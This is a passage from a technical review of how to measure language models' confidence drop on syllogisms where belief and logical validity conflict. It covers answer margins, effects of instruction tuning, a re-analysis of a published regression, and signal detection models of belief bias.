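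Suppose that an invalid argument lowers the log-odds of "valid" by 1 in two models. The first model initially gives "valid" a probability of 0.75, and the effect is obvious in both log-odds and probability. The second starts at 0.999, so its probability barely changes, and a researcher who plotted only probabilities might conclude that the model was insensitive to the argument. Entropy has the same problem, because it is close to zero when one answer has nearly all the probability.

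Log-odds have the opposite weakness. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, about as much as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50, though it would hardly ever change what the model writes. A few such items can dominate an average, and their log-odds depend on the tiny probability of the answer the model didn't choose. Holtzman and colleagues warn that very low probabilities are poorly calibrated. It therefore makes sense to measure the drop in log-odds, as the answer margin does, and to report the median and the raw probabilities as well.

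### Instruction tuning and written reasoning

Many answer probabilities are close to 0 or 1 because most models in use have had instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compares a model called Pythia with Dolly, the same model after instruction tuning. On questions about causes, average entropy fell from 1.32, close to the maximum, to 0.92 after tuning. Calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

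Other studies also link tuning to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after tuning. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format added another 2.74% to the error. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that tuning consistently raised confidence in three models while accuracy changed little. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports overconfidence after tuning on a broad multiple-choice exam, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used.

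A tuned model can still show a confidence drop, because it can be overconfident about every argument and yet less confident about conflict items. But tuning makes it harder to compare models. If tuning doubled all of a model's log-odds, it would also double the drop in the margin, without making the model any more sensitive to validity relative to belief. Lampinen and colleagues found much larger log-probabilities in their two tuned models, especially GPT-3.5. When they analysed confidence, they measured each model's margins in units of their own standard deviation, which puts the models on a common scale but doesn't show how large the effect is in probability.

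Written reasoning can make a model even more confident in its final answer. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models were more confident in their answers when they reasoned first, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers. In *Think or Not?* (2025), the entropy of the answer fell steadily as the reasoning model QwQ-32B worked through a problem.

This is probably because the model's own reasoning becomes part of the text from which it predicts the answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the conclusion follows", then "valid" is almost certain to come next, even if "valid" and "invalid" were about equally likely before the reasoning began. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows an extreme case in a model that handles both images and text. The researchers asked it to reason and answer several times in one conversation. After the first round, the probability of the answer rose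 almost to 1.

When a model is nearly certain of its answer, the answer's probability may no longer show whether the question was difficult for the model. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of a model that answers questions about images, one of which reasons first. It tests how well the entropy of the answer separates wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The version that answered immediately scored 0.899, and the one that reasoned scored 0.492. But a reasoning model from another family scored 0.716, so reasoning doesn't always remove this signal.

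For syllogisms, the simplest remedy is to have the model answer immediately, though the result then applies only to immediate answers. Another is to interrupt the reasoning, add a fixed opening for the answer, and read the probabilities of the tokens that follow, as *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. A researcher could do this at several points to see whether "valid" and "invalid" had similar probabilities before the model settled on one.

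### Other readings of confidence

Researchers can't always get token probabilities. Lampinen and colleagues could get them for GPT-3.5 only because they tested it during a short period when its developer allowed this. Researchers therefore also use other measures, which don't always agree with token probabilities.

One measure of confidence is the probability of the conclusion's own words, which requires access to the model's probabilities but can be read without asking it for a judgment. Shi and colleagues measure surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is higher for less expected words. In their example, the surprisal of "Valletta" as the capital of Malta was 0.16 with no premise. It rose to 2.5 after a premise that the capital was Brasília, and to 12.8 when the words "since" and "therefore" linked the two sentences.

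The probability a model assigns to a conclusion measures how expected the conclusion is, not whether it follows from the premises. "Roses are flowers" is a likely sentence after almost any premises, so its probability should agree with the model's judgement when that judgement follows belief, and may differ when it doesn't. Comparing the probability with and without the premises removes some of the influence of belief. Even then, the method is better suited to detecting contradiction than invalidity, because Shi and colleagues group conclusions that the premises leave open, such as the one about roses, with conclusions that follow from them.

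Another measure is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. For an immediate one-word answer, this share approaches the rescaled token probability as the number of samples grows, if the researcher discards other replies and leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. Many researchers alter them with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds double, so an answer with a probability of 0.75 appears in about 90% of samples. Sampling also adds random error, typically about 4 percentage points when a probability of 0.75 is estimated from 100 samples. Distinguishing 0.999 from 0.997 takes thousands of samples.

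When a model reasons before answering, the share of samples that give an answer can differ sharply from the token probability of that answer. A model might conclude "valid" in 70 of 100 samples and give that word a probability above 0.99 each time it does. The token probability shows only that the answer matched the reasoning before it. Repeated sampling is more informative because it shows how often the model's reasoning leads to a different answer.

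Finally, a researcher can ask the model to state its confidence, which is the closest equivalent to the ratings that people gave in the experiments of the previous section. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral on questions that included formal fallacies, and found a strong tendency to overstate confidence. When the models were asked to reconsider, those that kept their answer were more often right, but the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first. If a model reports 100% confidence for every argument, its ratings will not show a drop on conflict items, even if its token probabilities do.

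Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities directly. They asked models to rate their agreement with health claims on a seven-point scale and to state a confidence between 0 and 1. They then subtracted a measure of certainty based on entropy:

gap = stated confidence − (1 − normalised entropy)

Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by its maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1. The gap between stated confidence and 1 minus the normalised entropy was substantial in Qwen3.5-9B but small in Llama-3.3-70B, so agreement between the two measures depends on the model. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the two measures aren't on the same scale. In the roses example, a model that stated a confidence of 0.75 would be reporting its answer probability exactly, but the gap would still be 0.56 because 1 minus the normalised entropy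 is only 0.19.

### The confidence drop as a formula

The confidence drop compares average answer margins:

confidence drop = mean *M* on no-conflict items − mean *M* on conflict items, counting belief-following answers only

A simple model shows why the restriction is necessary. Suppose that belief adds *b* to the log-odds of the belief-following answer, and validity adds *v* to the log-odds of the correct answer. On a no-conflict item these are the same answer, so its margin is *b* + *v*. On a conflict item, belief and validity favor different answers. If belief has the larger effect, the language model gives the belief-following answer with a margin of *b* − *v*, so the margin drops by (*b* + *v*) − (*b* − *v*) = 2*v*. This drop depends only on the effect of validity, and is zero if validity has no effect.

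If validity is stronger, the model gives the correct answer with a margin of *v* − *b*. The difference is now (*b* + *v*) − (*v* − *b*) = 2*b*, which is twice the strength of belief. An average over all answers would mix the two quantities, and a large "drop" could come from a model that was very good at logic but slightly swayed by content. Real models may not simply add belief and validity, but the unsigned margin has the same problem whenever the answer changes. For example, if the probability of "valid" falls from 0.60 to 0.40, the margin is 0.41 both times and doesn't show the shift.

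The restriction biases the comparison because it removes more conflict items than no-conflict items, and the ones it removes are those on which belief is weak. For example, if two topics have *b* = 1 and *b* = 8, and *v* is 1.5 for both, the no-conflict margins are 2.5 and 9.5, with a mean of 6.0. The model answers the first topic's conflict item correctly, so that item is excluded, leaving only the second topic's, which has a margin of 6.5. The formula therefore gives a confidence drop of −0.5, even though validity lowered the log-odds of the belief-following answer on both topics.

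The researcher can solve this by pairing each conflict item with a no-conflict item that has the same conclusion, and keeping the pair only if the model's answers to both follow belief. In the example, that leaves the second topic, with a drop of 9.5 − 6.5 = 3.0, which is 2*v* as it should be. The two cigarette arguments from the first section form such a pair. The belief-following answer to both is "valid", so a constant lean toward that word would raise both margins equally.

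## Do models' probabilities fall on conflict items?

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares answer probabilities on conflict and no-conflict items using only the answers that follow belief. The closest evidence is a confidence analysis by Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. It uses response times that they collected from people in 2023, so it does not appear in the first version of their preprint, from 2022, which covered only models.

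One study found no reliable difference in confidence between conflict and no-conflict syllogisms. However, its analysis controlled for whether each answer was correct, which can hide a drop in probability on conflict items.

### Five models and 96 syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues tested five models, all from 2023 or earlier. Chinchilla, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L were trained only to predict text, while Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 were also instruction-tuned. The researchers wrote new syllogisms by hand so the models could not have seen them in training. The four arguments in each cluster share three categories. In the cluster about reptiles, animals and flowers, the valid argument with a believable conclusion is "No flowers are animals; all reptiles are animals; therefore no flowers are reptiles." The other three arguments rearrange these categories into the other combinations of validity and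 believability, so unfamiliar words can't explain a difference among the four.

Twelve clusters give 48 arguments, but the 2024 article reports 96, so each argument seems to have appeared in two versions. Half of the 96 are conflict items. There were also versions with invented words, for which belief favors neither answer.

All five models were more accurate on the no-conflict items. The counts below follow from the accuracy statistics Lampinen and colleagues report for each model.

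| Model | Right on no-conflict items (of 48) | Right on conflict items (of 48) | Wrong on conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 36 | 21 | 27 |
| PaLM 2-M | 41 | 13 | 35 |
| PaLM 2-L | 45 | 24 | 24 |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33 | 22 | 26 |
| Total | 199 | 104 | 136 |

Of the 480 answers, 70% followed belief. These were the 199 right answers on no-conflict items and the 136 wrong answers on conflict items. To find out whether the models' confidence dropped on conflict items, we would compare the margins of these two groups.

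### What the regression found

Lampinen and colleagues instead used a mixed-effects regression. It predicts the margin from several features at once and estimates how much each contributes when the others stay the same (its coefficient). It also allows for some models and some arguments having higher margins overall. They corrected the margins for some answers being likely regardless of the argument (DC-PMI) and expressed them in standard deviations for each model. The table gives the results for syllogisms. The *t* value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 count as statistically significant.

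| Feature | Coefficient | Standard error | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is unbelievable | −0.27 | 0.07 | −3.86 |
| The argument uses invented words | −0.10 | 0.09 | −1.09 |
| Logic and belief agree | +0.08 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| The answer is correct | +0.50 | 0.10 | 4.76 |
| People's response time (logarithm) | −0.41 | 0.20 | −2.04 |

These figures come from the preprint's appendix. The 2024 article reports the same response-time result, apart from rounding, so it appears to use the same regression.

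Lampinen and colleagues describe this margin as unsigned in the caption that summarises their results. The coefficient for correct answers fits that description, because correctness shifted the margin by half a standard deviation and would normally shift a signed margin by more than one.

The models were less confident when the conclusion was unbelievable, but this is not evidence of conflict, because half of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions are no-conflict items. The models may have been less confident when they answered "invalid", or an unbelievable conclusion may have pushed them towards "invalid" less strongly than a believable one pushed them towards "valid".

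The regression's measure of conflict is whether logic and belief agree, and its coefficient was small and not significant. Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that confidence tends to be higher when expectations about the content are consistent with the logic. Their results section claims only that models are less confident when the conclusion violates beliefs. For syllogisms, the regression supports only this narrower claim. The broader claim holds for a simpler task, described below.

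The result for agreement is also less precise than it looks. Lampinen and colleagues describe this feature as 1 for no-conflict items and 0 for conflict items in their analysis of accuracy, but the confidence regression must have used a wider scale. With 394 data points and unexplained variation of 0.91 standard deviations, 0/1 coding would give a standard error of at least about 0.09, and the reported one is 0.06. If the scale ran from −1 to 1, which would fit, the difference between no-conflict and conflict items is twice the coefficient, or about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.40. The same arithmetic suggests that the difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions was more than 0.5 standard deviations, not 0.27.

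### How controlling for correctness can hide a drop

Suppose a model always follows belief and, as in the previous section, belief and validity each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, here 2.0 for belief and 0.5 for validity.

| Argument | Model's answer | No-conflict item? | Correct answer? | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins (valid, believable) | valid | yes | yes | 2.5 |
| Whales (valid, unbelievable) | invalid | no | no | 1.5 |
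| Roses (invalid, believable) | valid | no | no | 1.5 |
| Mice (invalid, unbelievable) | invalid | yes | yes | 2.5 |

The margin is 1.0 lower on the conflict items, so this model's confidence clearly drops. But the two yes/no columns are identical. In a regression that included both features, assigning the difference to correctness, to agreement between logic and belief, or to any mixture of the two would fit the data equally well.

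Lampinen and colleagues could estimate both coefficients because the five real models didn't always follow belief. Of the 480 answers, 145 went against belief: 104 right answers on conflict items and 41 wrong answers on no-conflict items. Across all 480, being correct and being a no-conflict item had a correlation of about 0.4.

As a result, the coefficient for agreement compares no-conflict with conflict items when the answers are equally correct. We are instead asking about the confidence drop, which compares *right* answers on no-conflict items with *wrong* answers on conflict items.

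The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose that the model gets every no-conflict item right, and that its average margin is 2.5 on those items, 2.3 for right answers on conflict items and 1.5 for wrong answers on conflict items. The regression gives correctness a coefficient of 2.3 − 1.5 = 0.8 and agreement a coefficient of 2.5 − 2.3 = 0.2. The drop among belief-following answers is the sum of the two coefficients, 2.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. Someone who looked only at the agreement coefficient would think that conflict hardly mattered.

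We can add the coefficients for the real models in the same way. Believability cancels because half of the conflict items and half of the no-conflict items have unbelievable conclusions. Correctness contributes 0.50 and agreement 0.08 or 0.17, depending on the scale, so the regression predicts a confidence drop of about 0.6 standard deviations. Even if the errors in the two estimates were perfectly correlated, the sum would be about three standard errors from zero. The published figures therefore suggest that confidence drops among belief-following answers, although Lampinen and colleagues don't report such a drop.

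This is a prediction from a fitted formula, though, and the formula assumes that correct answers have margins larger by the same amount on every kind of argument, including those with invented words. If correct answers had larger margins mainly on arguments with invented words, the prediction would exaggerate the drop on arguments with real content. The assumption may not hold, because the link between correctness and confidence varied between tasks. Lampinen and colleagues found no such link on the Wason selection task, in which the model chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule.

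The way Lampinen and colleagues selected their data makes it even harder to separate correctness from conflict. To relate margins to people's response times, they matched a model's right answers with people's right answers and its wrong answers with people's wrong answers. They therefore had to leave out cases where the model was right and no person was, and cases where the model was wrong and every person was right. People mostly follow belief too, so the missing cases are probably ones in which the model went against belief, and the regression needs those cases to tell correctness and conflict apart.

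Controlling for people's response times could also hide part of a drop in the models' probabilities. Robison and Unsworth found that people tend to be slower on conflict syllogisms. If the models were also less confident on these, the regression might attribute some of the difference to response time.

Finally, the regression gives one coefficient for all five models, which didn't behave alike. Lampinen and colleagues report that Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M relied more on content than on logic, while GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted some invalid ones. If probabilities fell sharply in one model and not at all in another, the shared coefficient would show a moderate drop for both.

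Lampinen and colleagues have made the answers of both people and models public, so a researcher could test this more directly by keeping only the belief-following answers and comparing their margins within each cluster. A drop of 0.6 standard deviations would be obvious with all five models together, where the standard error would be about 0.11, but only just detectable for a single model, where it would be about 0.25. Both standard errors would be somewhat larger in practice, because two versions of the same argument are not independent.

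### When the answers follow logic

Content affects confidence most clearly in a simpler task, in which the model reads the start of a sentence and chooses its ending. One example begins "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are", and the options are "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The first option is both logically valid and true in the real world. In the conflict version, the sentence begins "If seas are smaller than puddles". The valid ending is then "bigger than seas", which is false in the real world. Lampinen and colleagues used Gopher, a large language model, to generate the comparisons, removed the false and subjective ones by hand, and made 78 questions of each type.

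The models answered nearly all of these questions correctly, and conflict made no significant difference to any model's accuracy. The test statistics imply that Chinchilla had the largest gap, with 75 of 78 right when logic and belief agreed and 68 of 78 when they conflicted. For each of the other four models, the two scores differed by at most two questions.

After Lampinen and colleagues controlled for correctness and people's response times, the margins were 0.61 standard deviations higher when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted (*t* = 4.56). Correctness confounds this comparison much less than it does for syllogisms, because nearly all the answers are right and so correctness can't indicate whether an item involves conflict.

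On the sentence task, logic decides the answer and belief seems to make the model less sure of it. These roles are reversed on the syllogisms of interest, where the question is whether validity makes the model less sure of an answer decided by belief. As the previous section explained, when logic decides the answer, the difference in margins measures how strongly the model responds to belief. It doesn't show that validity would still affect a model whose answers followed belief.

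Sentences with invented words ("If vuffs are smaller than feps") complicate this evidence about belief. Belief had no influence on these items, so their margins should have fallen between those for agreement and those for conflict. Instead, they were 0.18 standard deviations below the margins for conflict, a difference that was not significant. Perhaps belief raises confidence when it agrees with logic but lowers it little when it conflicts. Or perhaps invented words lower the margins for a separate reason, such as being unfamiliar.

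Still, the task shows that answer probabilities can reveal an influence of belief that accuracy misses. A smaller margin between the answers' probabilities makes the answer easier to change. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the instructions from the prompt, Chinchilla's accuracy on the conflict questions fell noticeably, which suggests that the influence matters.

### Which newer models still make enough mistakes

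Measuring the drop requires a model that often gives wrong, belief-following answers. The study of 14 models by Poddar and colleagues shows roughly how common such models were at the end of 2025. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on no-conflict items than on conflict items, and 12 of the 14 did better on no-conflict items. Models that reasoned better overall tended to have smaller gaps (a correlation of −0.57), and the best models had gaps of less than 2 points.

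Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 100% of the no-conflict items and 98.6% of the conflict items. It made about one mistake in 78 arguments, which is too few to calculate an average margin for wrong answers. A researcher could write harder arguments, but mistakes might then come more from the difficulty of the logic than from belief.

Most of Llama 3.2 3B's mistakes seem to come from answer bias, although its accuracy scores, 82.0% on the no-conflict items and only 35.2% on the conflict items, make it look far more suitable. It accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, which together with those scores implies that it rejected all but one or two of the 84 invalid ones. A model that followed belief would accept arguments like the one about roses, but Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever did. It also accepted only about 4 of the 18 valid arguments with believable conclusions.

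The problem is worse because 38 of the 78 conflict items are valid arguments with invented words, whose conclusions Poddar and colleagues seem to have counted as unbelievable. Rejecting one of these arguments is a mistake, but it isn't the result of following belief, since nobody has beliefs about "blargs" and "zimons". A test of the confidence drop on this set should use only the 40 conflict items with real content.

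It would also need a finer measure of confidence. When Poddar and colleagues allowed random variation in the answers, they took up to ten samples of each answer and measured confidence as the share that agreed. If the first five samples were the same, they stopped and recorded full confidence. This would happen 77% of the time for an answer with a probability of 0.95, and 59% of the time for one with a probability of 0.90. Most answers at either probability would therefore be recorded with full confidence, so moderate drops in confidence would be hard to see.

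*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) compares models' confidence across logical arguments built on "if" and "or", including some about what is necessarily or possibly true. For each logical form, it compares the models' average confidence with the average perplexity of the text, a measure of how unexpected the wording is. These averages can't show a confidence drop because they don't separate belief-following answers from the rest.

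It found that the models tended to answer "No" to questions about what is necessarily true, a tendency that did not appear in the human experiments. This matters for test design because it shows that an answer bias can depend on the form of the argument, and DC-PMI would not remove such a bias. If valid and invalid arguments differed in form, their margins could differ even in a model insensitive to validity.

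Mid-sized open models that answer immediately are better candidates than Llama 3.2 3B or Gemini 2.5 Pro, because researchers can read their probabilities directly and some of them make mistakes that follow belief. Lampinen and colleagues found strong content biases on syllogisms in Gemma 7B, a small open model, although its overall performance was low. Qwen2.5-32B, which Bertolazzi and colleagues tested, looks more promising. Its mistakes mostly follow belief and include both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, as its accuracy scores in the first section show. At the same error rates, it would make about 70 belief-following errors on 100 conflict items of each kind, roughly twice as many as any of the five older models made.

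## Would a fall show validity tracking or only a hard item?

If a model such as Qwen2.5-32B were clearly less confident on items where belief and validity conflict, there would be two possible explanations. One is validity tracking, meaning that an argument's validity shifts the model's probabilities toward the correct answer, whichever answer belief favors. The other is that conflict items are harder, and the model is less confident on anything hard.

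The case for tracking is that Qwen2.5-32B accepted most valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but hardly any invalid ones, so something closely related to validity affects its answers. If this influence varies in strength, it should often be present but too weak to outweigh belief. The model would then wrongly reject the whale argument, but give that answer a lower probability than if the conclusion didn't follow. But the influence might be all or nothing. If the model works out the logic of some arguments and ignores the logic of others, its errors come from the ones it ignored, and validity has no effect on those errors.

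A fall might reflect only difficulty, because a model's probabilities tend to be more even on hard questions. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) uses this tendency to estimate how hard exam questions are, assuming that a model's uncertainty correlates with students' performance. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) tests this assumption by comparing the share of students who got each question right with the probabilities that a model gives the options, averaged over different orderings. This method doesn't require the model to detect a conflict. A syllogism might be hard because its wording is unusual, or because people disagree about similar arguments in the model's training text. Either could make the model less certain even if it had not worked out whether the conclusion follows.

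Some research on people also supports the difficulty explanation. In *Mechanisms of belief-logic conflict detection and early intuitive reasoning*, Kosourikhina (2025) found that several cues affected people's confidence in their judgements of syllogisms, but conflict between belief and logic did not. In base-rate problems, confidence depended on how inconsistent the cues were overall. A model might likewise become less certain whenever different features of an argument favor different answers. That would count as tracking validity only if validity was one of those features.

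### A simple model of the answer

A simple formula, for illustration only, shows what a drop can and cannot reveal. It adds an answer bias to the effects of belief and validity used earlier. If *L* is the log-odds of "valid", then

*L* = *a* + *bB* + *cV*

*B* is +1 for a believable conclusion and −1 for an unbelievable one. *V* is +1 for a valid argument and −1 for an invalid one. The answer bias is *a*, the strength of belief is *b*, and the strength of validity is *c*. If *b* is greater than |*a*| + |*c*|, every answer follows belief.

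*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses a similar sum to describe how a language model takes on a behavior such as a persona. It adds the model's starting log-odds to a term for the evidence in the prompt. This is a precedent for adding effects in log-odds, but it doesn't show that belief and validity combine this way.

The table gives the margins for the four arguments from the first section, with an example in which *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.6.

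| Argument | Log-odds of "valid" | Answer | Margin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robins (valid, believable) | *a* + *b* + *c* | valid | *a* + *b* + *c* | 3.1 |
| Roses (invalid, believable) | *a* + *b* − *c* | valid | *a* + *b* − *c* | 1.9 |
| Whales (valid, unbelievable) | *a* − *b* + *c* | invalid | *b* − *a* − *c* | 0.9 |
| Mice (invalid, unbelievable) | *a* − *b* − *c* | invalid | *b* − *a* + *c* | 2.1 |

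The no-conflict items are robins and mice. When we average their margins, the answer bias cancels and leaves *b* + *c*, or 2.6 in the example. The conflict items, roses and whales, average *b* − *c*, or 1.4. The confidence drop is therefore 2*c*, or 1.2, the same as without an answer bias.

The answer bias doesn't cancel if the researcher uses only valid or only invalid arguments. With only valid arguments, the drop is the margin for robins minus the margin for whales, 2*c* + 2*a*, or 2.2. With only invalid arguments, it is the margin for mice minus the margin for roses, 2*c* − 2*a*, or 0.2. The same model could therefore show a large drop or almost none, depending on which arguments the researcher chose.

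### How answer bias produces a false drop

Now suppose validity has no effect, so *c* = 0, while *a* and *b* stay the same. The margins are then 2.5 for robins and roses and 1.5 for whales and mice. The drop across all four arguments is zero, as it should be, but the margin on valid arguments alone still falls by 1.0, from 2.5 to 1.5.

This false drop appears because the model leans toward "valid". Belief and the lean both favor "valid" for the robin argument, but for the whale argument belief favors "invalid". On invalid arguments alone the difference is −1.0, because the lean agrees with belief for the argument about roses but not for the one about mice. The response times described earlier have a similar pattern, with differences in opposite directions for valid and invalid arguments.

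A drop on valid arguments alone is poor evidence of tracking, however large or statistically reliable. A researcher should report the difference for valid and invalid arguments separately, as well as the overall drop. If the two differences are about equal in size and opposite in sign, answer bias is the likely cause.

### Separating answer bias from sensitivity

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate a lean toward one answer from the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) apply it to syllogisms in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*. They assume that valid arguments seem stronger on average to the person judging them, though some invalid ones seem stronger than some valid ones. The person answers "valid" whenever an argument's apparent strength exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Discriminability, written *d*′, is the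 distance between the average strengths of valid and invalid arguments, measured in units of their spread.

In the simple formula, raising *a* has the same effect as lowering the criterion, and 2*c* is the log-odds distance between valid and invalid arguments. The confidence drop is therefore closely related to discriminability, but it is calculated only from answers that follow belief.

Accuracy on conflict and no-conflict items measures something different, as Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, show with some algebra. Let *H* be the share of valid arguments that people accept and *F* the share of invalid ones, each measured separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions. With equal numbers of all four kinds of argument:

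accuracy on no-conflict items = ½ × (*H* believable + 1 − *F* unbelievable)

accuracy on conflict items = ½ × (*H* unbelievable + 1 − *F* believable)

gap = ½ × (*H* believable + *F* believable) − ½ × (*H* unbelievable + *F* unbelievable)

The gap is how much more often people answer "valid" to believable conclusions than to unbelievable ones. In an experiment by Dube, Rotello and Heit, people accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68% and 32% when it was unbelievable. The gap was about 23 percentage points, even though believability did not affect how well people told valid from invalid arguments.

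This kind of gap can appear even when the arguments have no believable or unbelievable content. In another experiment by Dube and colleagues, people judged abstract syllogisms. Half were valid, but one group was told that 85% were and the other that 15% were. Rotello and Heit treated the first group's answers as if the conclusions were believable and the second group's as if they were unbelievable. "Accuracy" was then 74% on the no-conflict items and 44% on the conflict items.

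Bertolazzi and colleagues' content effect is the same quantity as this gap. It measures how far believability shifts the answers and doesn't show whether validity affects them. The confidence drop measures the effect of validity, because it compares valid with invalid arguments while keeping believability the same. When every answer follows belief, the drop equals the average log-odds of "valid" for valid arguments minus the average for invalid ones. In the example, these averages are 1.1 and −0.1, so the drop is again 1.2.

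### Do belief and validity simply add?

The additive formula assumes that validity has the same effect whether the conclusion is believable or not. Most older theories of belief bias hold that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Dube, Rotello and Heit disputed this, arguing that belief changes only people's willingness to answer "valid".

Stephens and colleagues tested both ideas with syllogisms that contained an invented word, such as "No beers are krabbers", to limit the influence of the premises' believability. In their first experiment, 38 students accepted 83% of valid and 56% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, a difference of 27 percentage points. When the conclusions were unbelievable, they accepted 71% and 37%, a difference of 34 points. In log-odds, the two differences are almost equal, at 1.34 and 1.43, so the larger difference in percentage points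 may not mean that the students reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions.

Stephens and colleagues also fitted a signal detection model that used the students' confidence ratings. Letting the criterion vary with believability improved the fit greatly, while letting discriminability vary did not noticeably improve it. They found the same in an experiment where 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The simple log-odds calculation agrees less well there, giving differences of 1.19 and 1.76, so that result depends more on their full model. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) argue the same in *Belief bias is response bias*, using a two-step model of this kind.

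Other psychologists, including Klauer and Kellen, have proposed that belief makes an argument seem stronger without changing the criterion. This makes no difference for the confidence drop, because *b* can stand for either effect. Whether belief also changes discriminability matters more. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, found that it did for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The effect disappeared when people had little time or low cognitive capacity.

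Even then, the formula's main result holds. If the strength of validity is 0.4 when the conclusion is believable and 0.8 when it is unbelievable, the margins are 2.9 for robins, 2.1 for roses, 0.7 for whales and 2.3 for mice. The drop is still 1.2, twice the average strength of validity.

In language models, too, the criterion seems easier to change than discriminability. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies signal detection theory to models' judgements and tests manipulations meant to alter response bias. In the 14 comparisons where no condition had pushed the answers to an extreme, the criterion always shifted reliably, while discriminability did so in only three. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

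As a check, a researcher could state in one prompt that most of the arguments are valid and in another that most are invalid. As long as the answers still follow belief, this should change the drop on valid arguments alone but not the drop on all four kinds. The change could be large. *Represented but misread* reports that, with one wording, a stated base rate shifted the log-odds by 1.35 in OLMo 2 before any post-training. If *a* changed by that much, the drop on valid arguments alone would change by 2.7.

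### Ordinary difficulty cancels

A balanced set of arguments also rules out many kinds of difficulty as the cause of a fall. If invalid forms are hard to follow, and this lowers the margin on every invalid argument by 1.0, the roses and mice arguments both lose 1.0. Only one of them is a conflict item, so the averages for conflict and no-conflict items fall by the same amount.

Difficulty that comes from the conclusion cancels in the same way. If models are less certain about unbelievable conclusions, as Lampinen and colleagues found, their certainty falls by the same amount on the whale and mouse items, only one of which is a conflict item.

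Differences in difficulty between syllogisms can therefore explain a drop in a balanced set only if something makes arguments hard when validity and believability disagree, but not when they agree. This might be the need to set aside a belief to follow the logic. It might also be false premises, because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues found that when people's inferences departed from the rules of probability, it was most often because they were underconfident about arguments with unbelievable premises.

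### When the cancellation fails

Difficulty cancels exactly only if its effects add on the scale the researcher uses. Suppose that validity has no effect (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 2, *c* = 0) and that valid forms are harder, which lowers their margins by 1.0. The margins are then 1.5 for robins, 0.5 for whales, 2.5 for roses and 1.5 for mice. Both the conflict and the no-conflict items average 1.5, so there is no drop. But averaging probabilities instead gives 0.818 for the no-conflict items and 0.773 for the conflict items, a false drop of more than 4 percentage points caused by the change of scale.

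Log-odds can also show a false drop if difficulty shrinks margins by a proportion rather than a fixed amount. Suppose invalid forms keep only 60% of their margins, which leaves margins of 2.5 for robins, 1.5 for whales, 1.5 for roses and 0.9 for mice. The no-conflict items (robins and mice) then average 1.7 and the conflict items (whales and roses) average 1.5, a false drop of 0.2. This drop depends on the model's lean toward "valid". It would be zero with no lean and −0.2 with an equal lean toward "invalid", so averaging over prompts that produce opposite leans would remove much of the error.

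Unequal numbers of the four kinds of argument can distort the comparison more. In the test set of Poddar and colleagues, most conflict items are valid and most no-conflict items are invalid. If a model's margins were 1.0 lower on valid arguments for any reason, this imbalance alone would produce a drop of about 0.5 on conflict items. Using only the arguments with real content, which are almost evenly balanced, would reduce the false drop to 0.05. Averaging each of the four kinds separately and giving the four averages equal weight would avoid the problem.

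Even a balanced set becomes unbalanced when the researcher keeps only the belief-following answers. Equal weighting corrects for the numbers of arguments that remain, and pairing arguments with the same conclusion, as described earlier, corrects for differences in belief. But the drop can still be too small if validity affects some arguments more than others. Suppose that validity has a strength of 0.6 on half of the pairs and 2.5 on the rest, with *b* = 2 and no answer bias. The model answers the conflict items correctly when the strength is 2.5, so only the pairs with a strength of 0.6 remain. The researcher finds a drop of 1.2, although the average effect of validity on the log-odds across all pairs is 3.1. A small drop among belief-following answers therefore doesn't mean that a model is generally insensitive to validity.

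### Two explanations with the same margins

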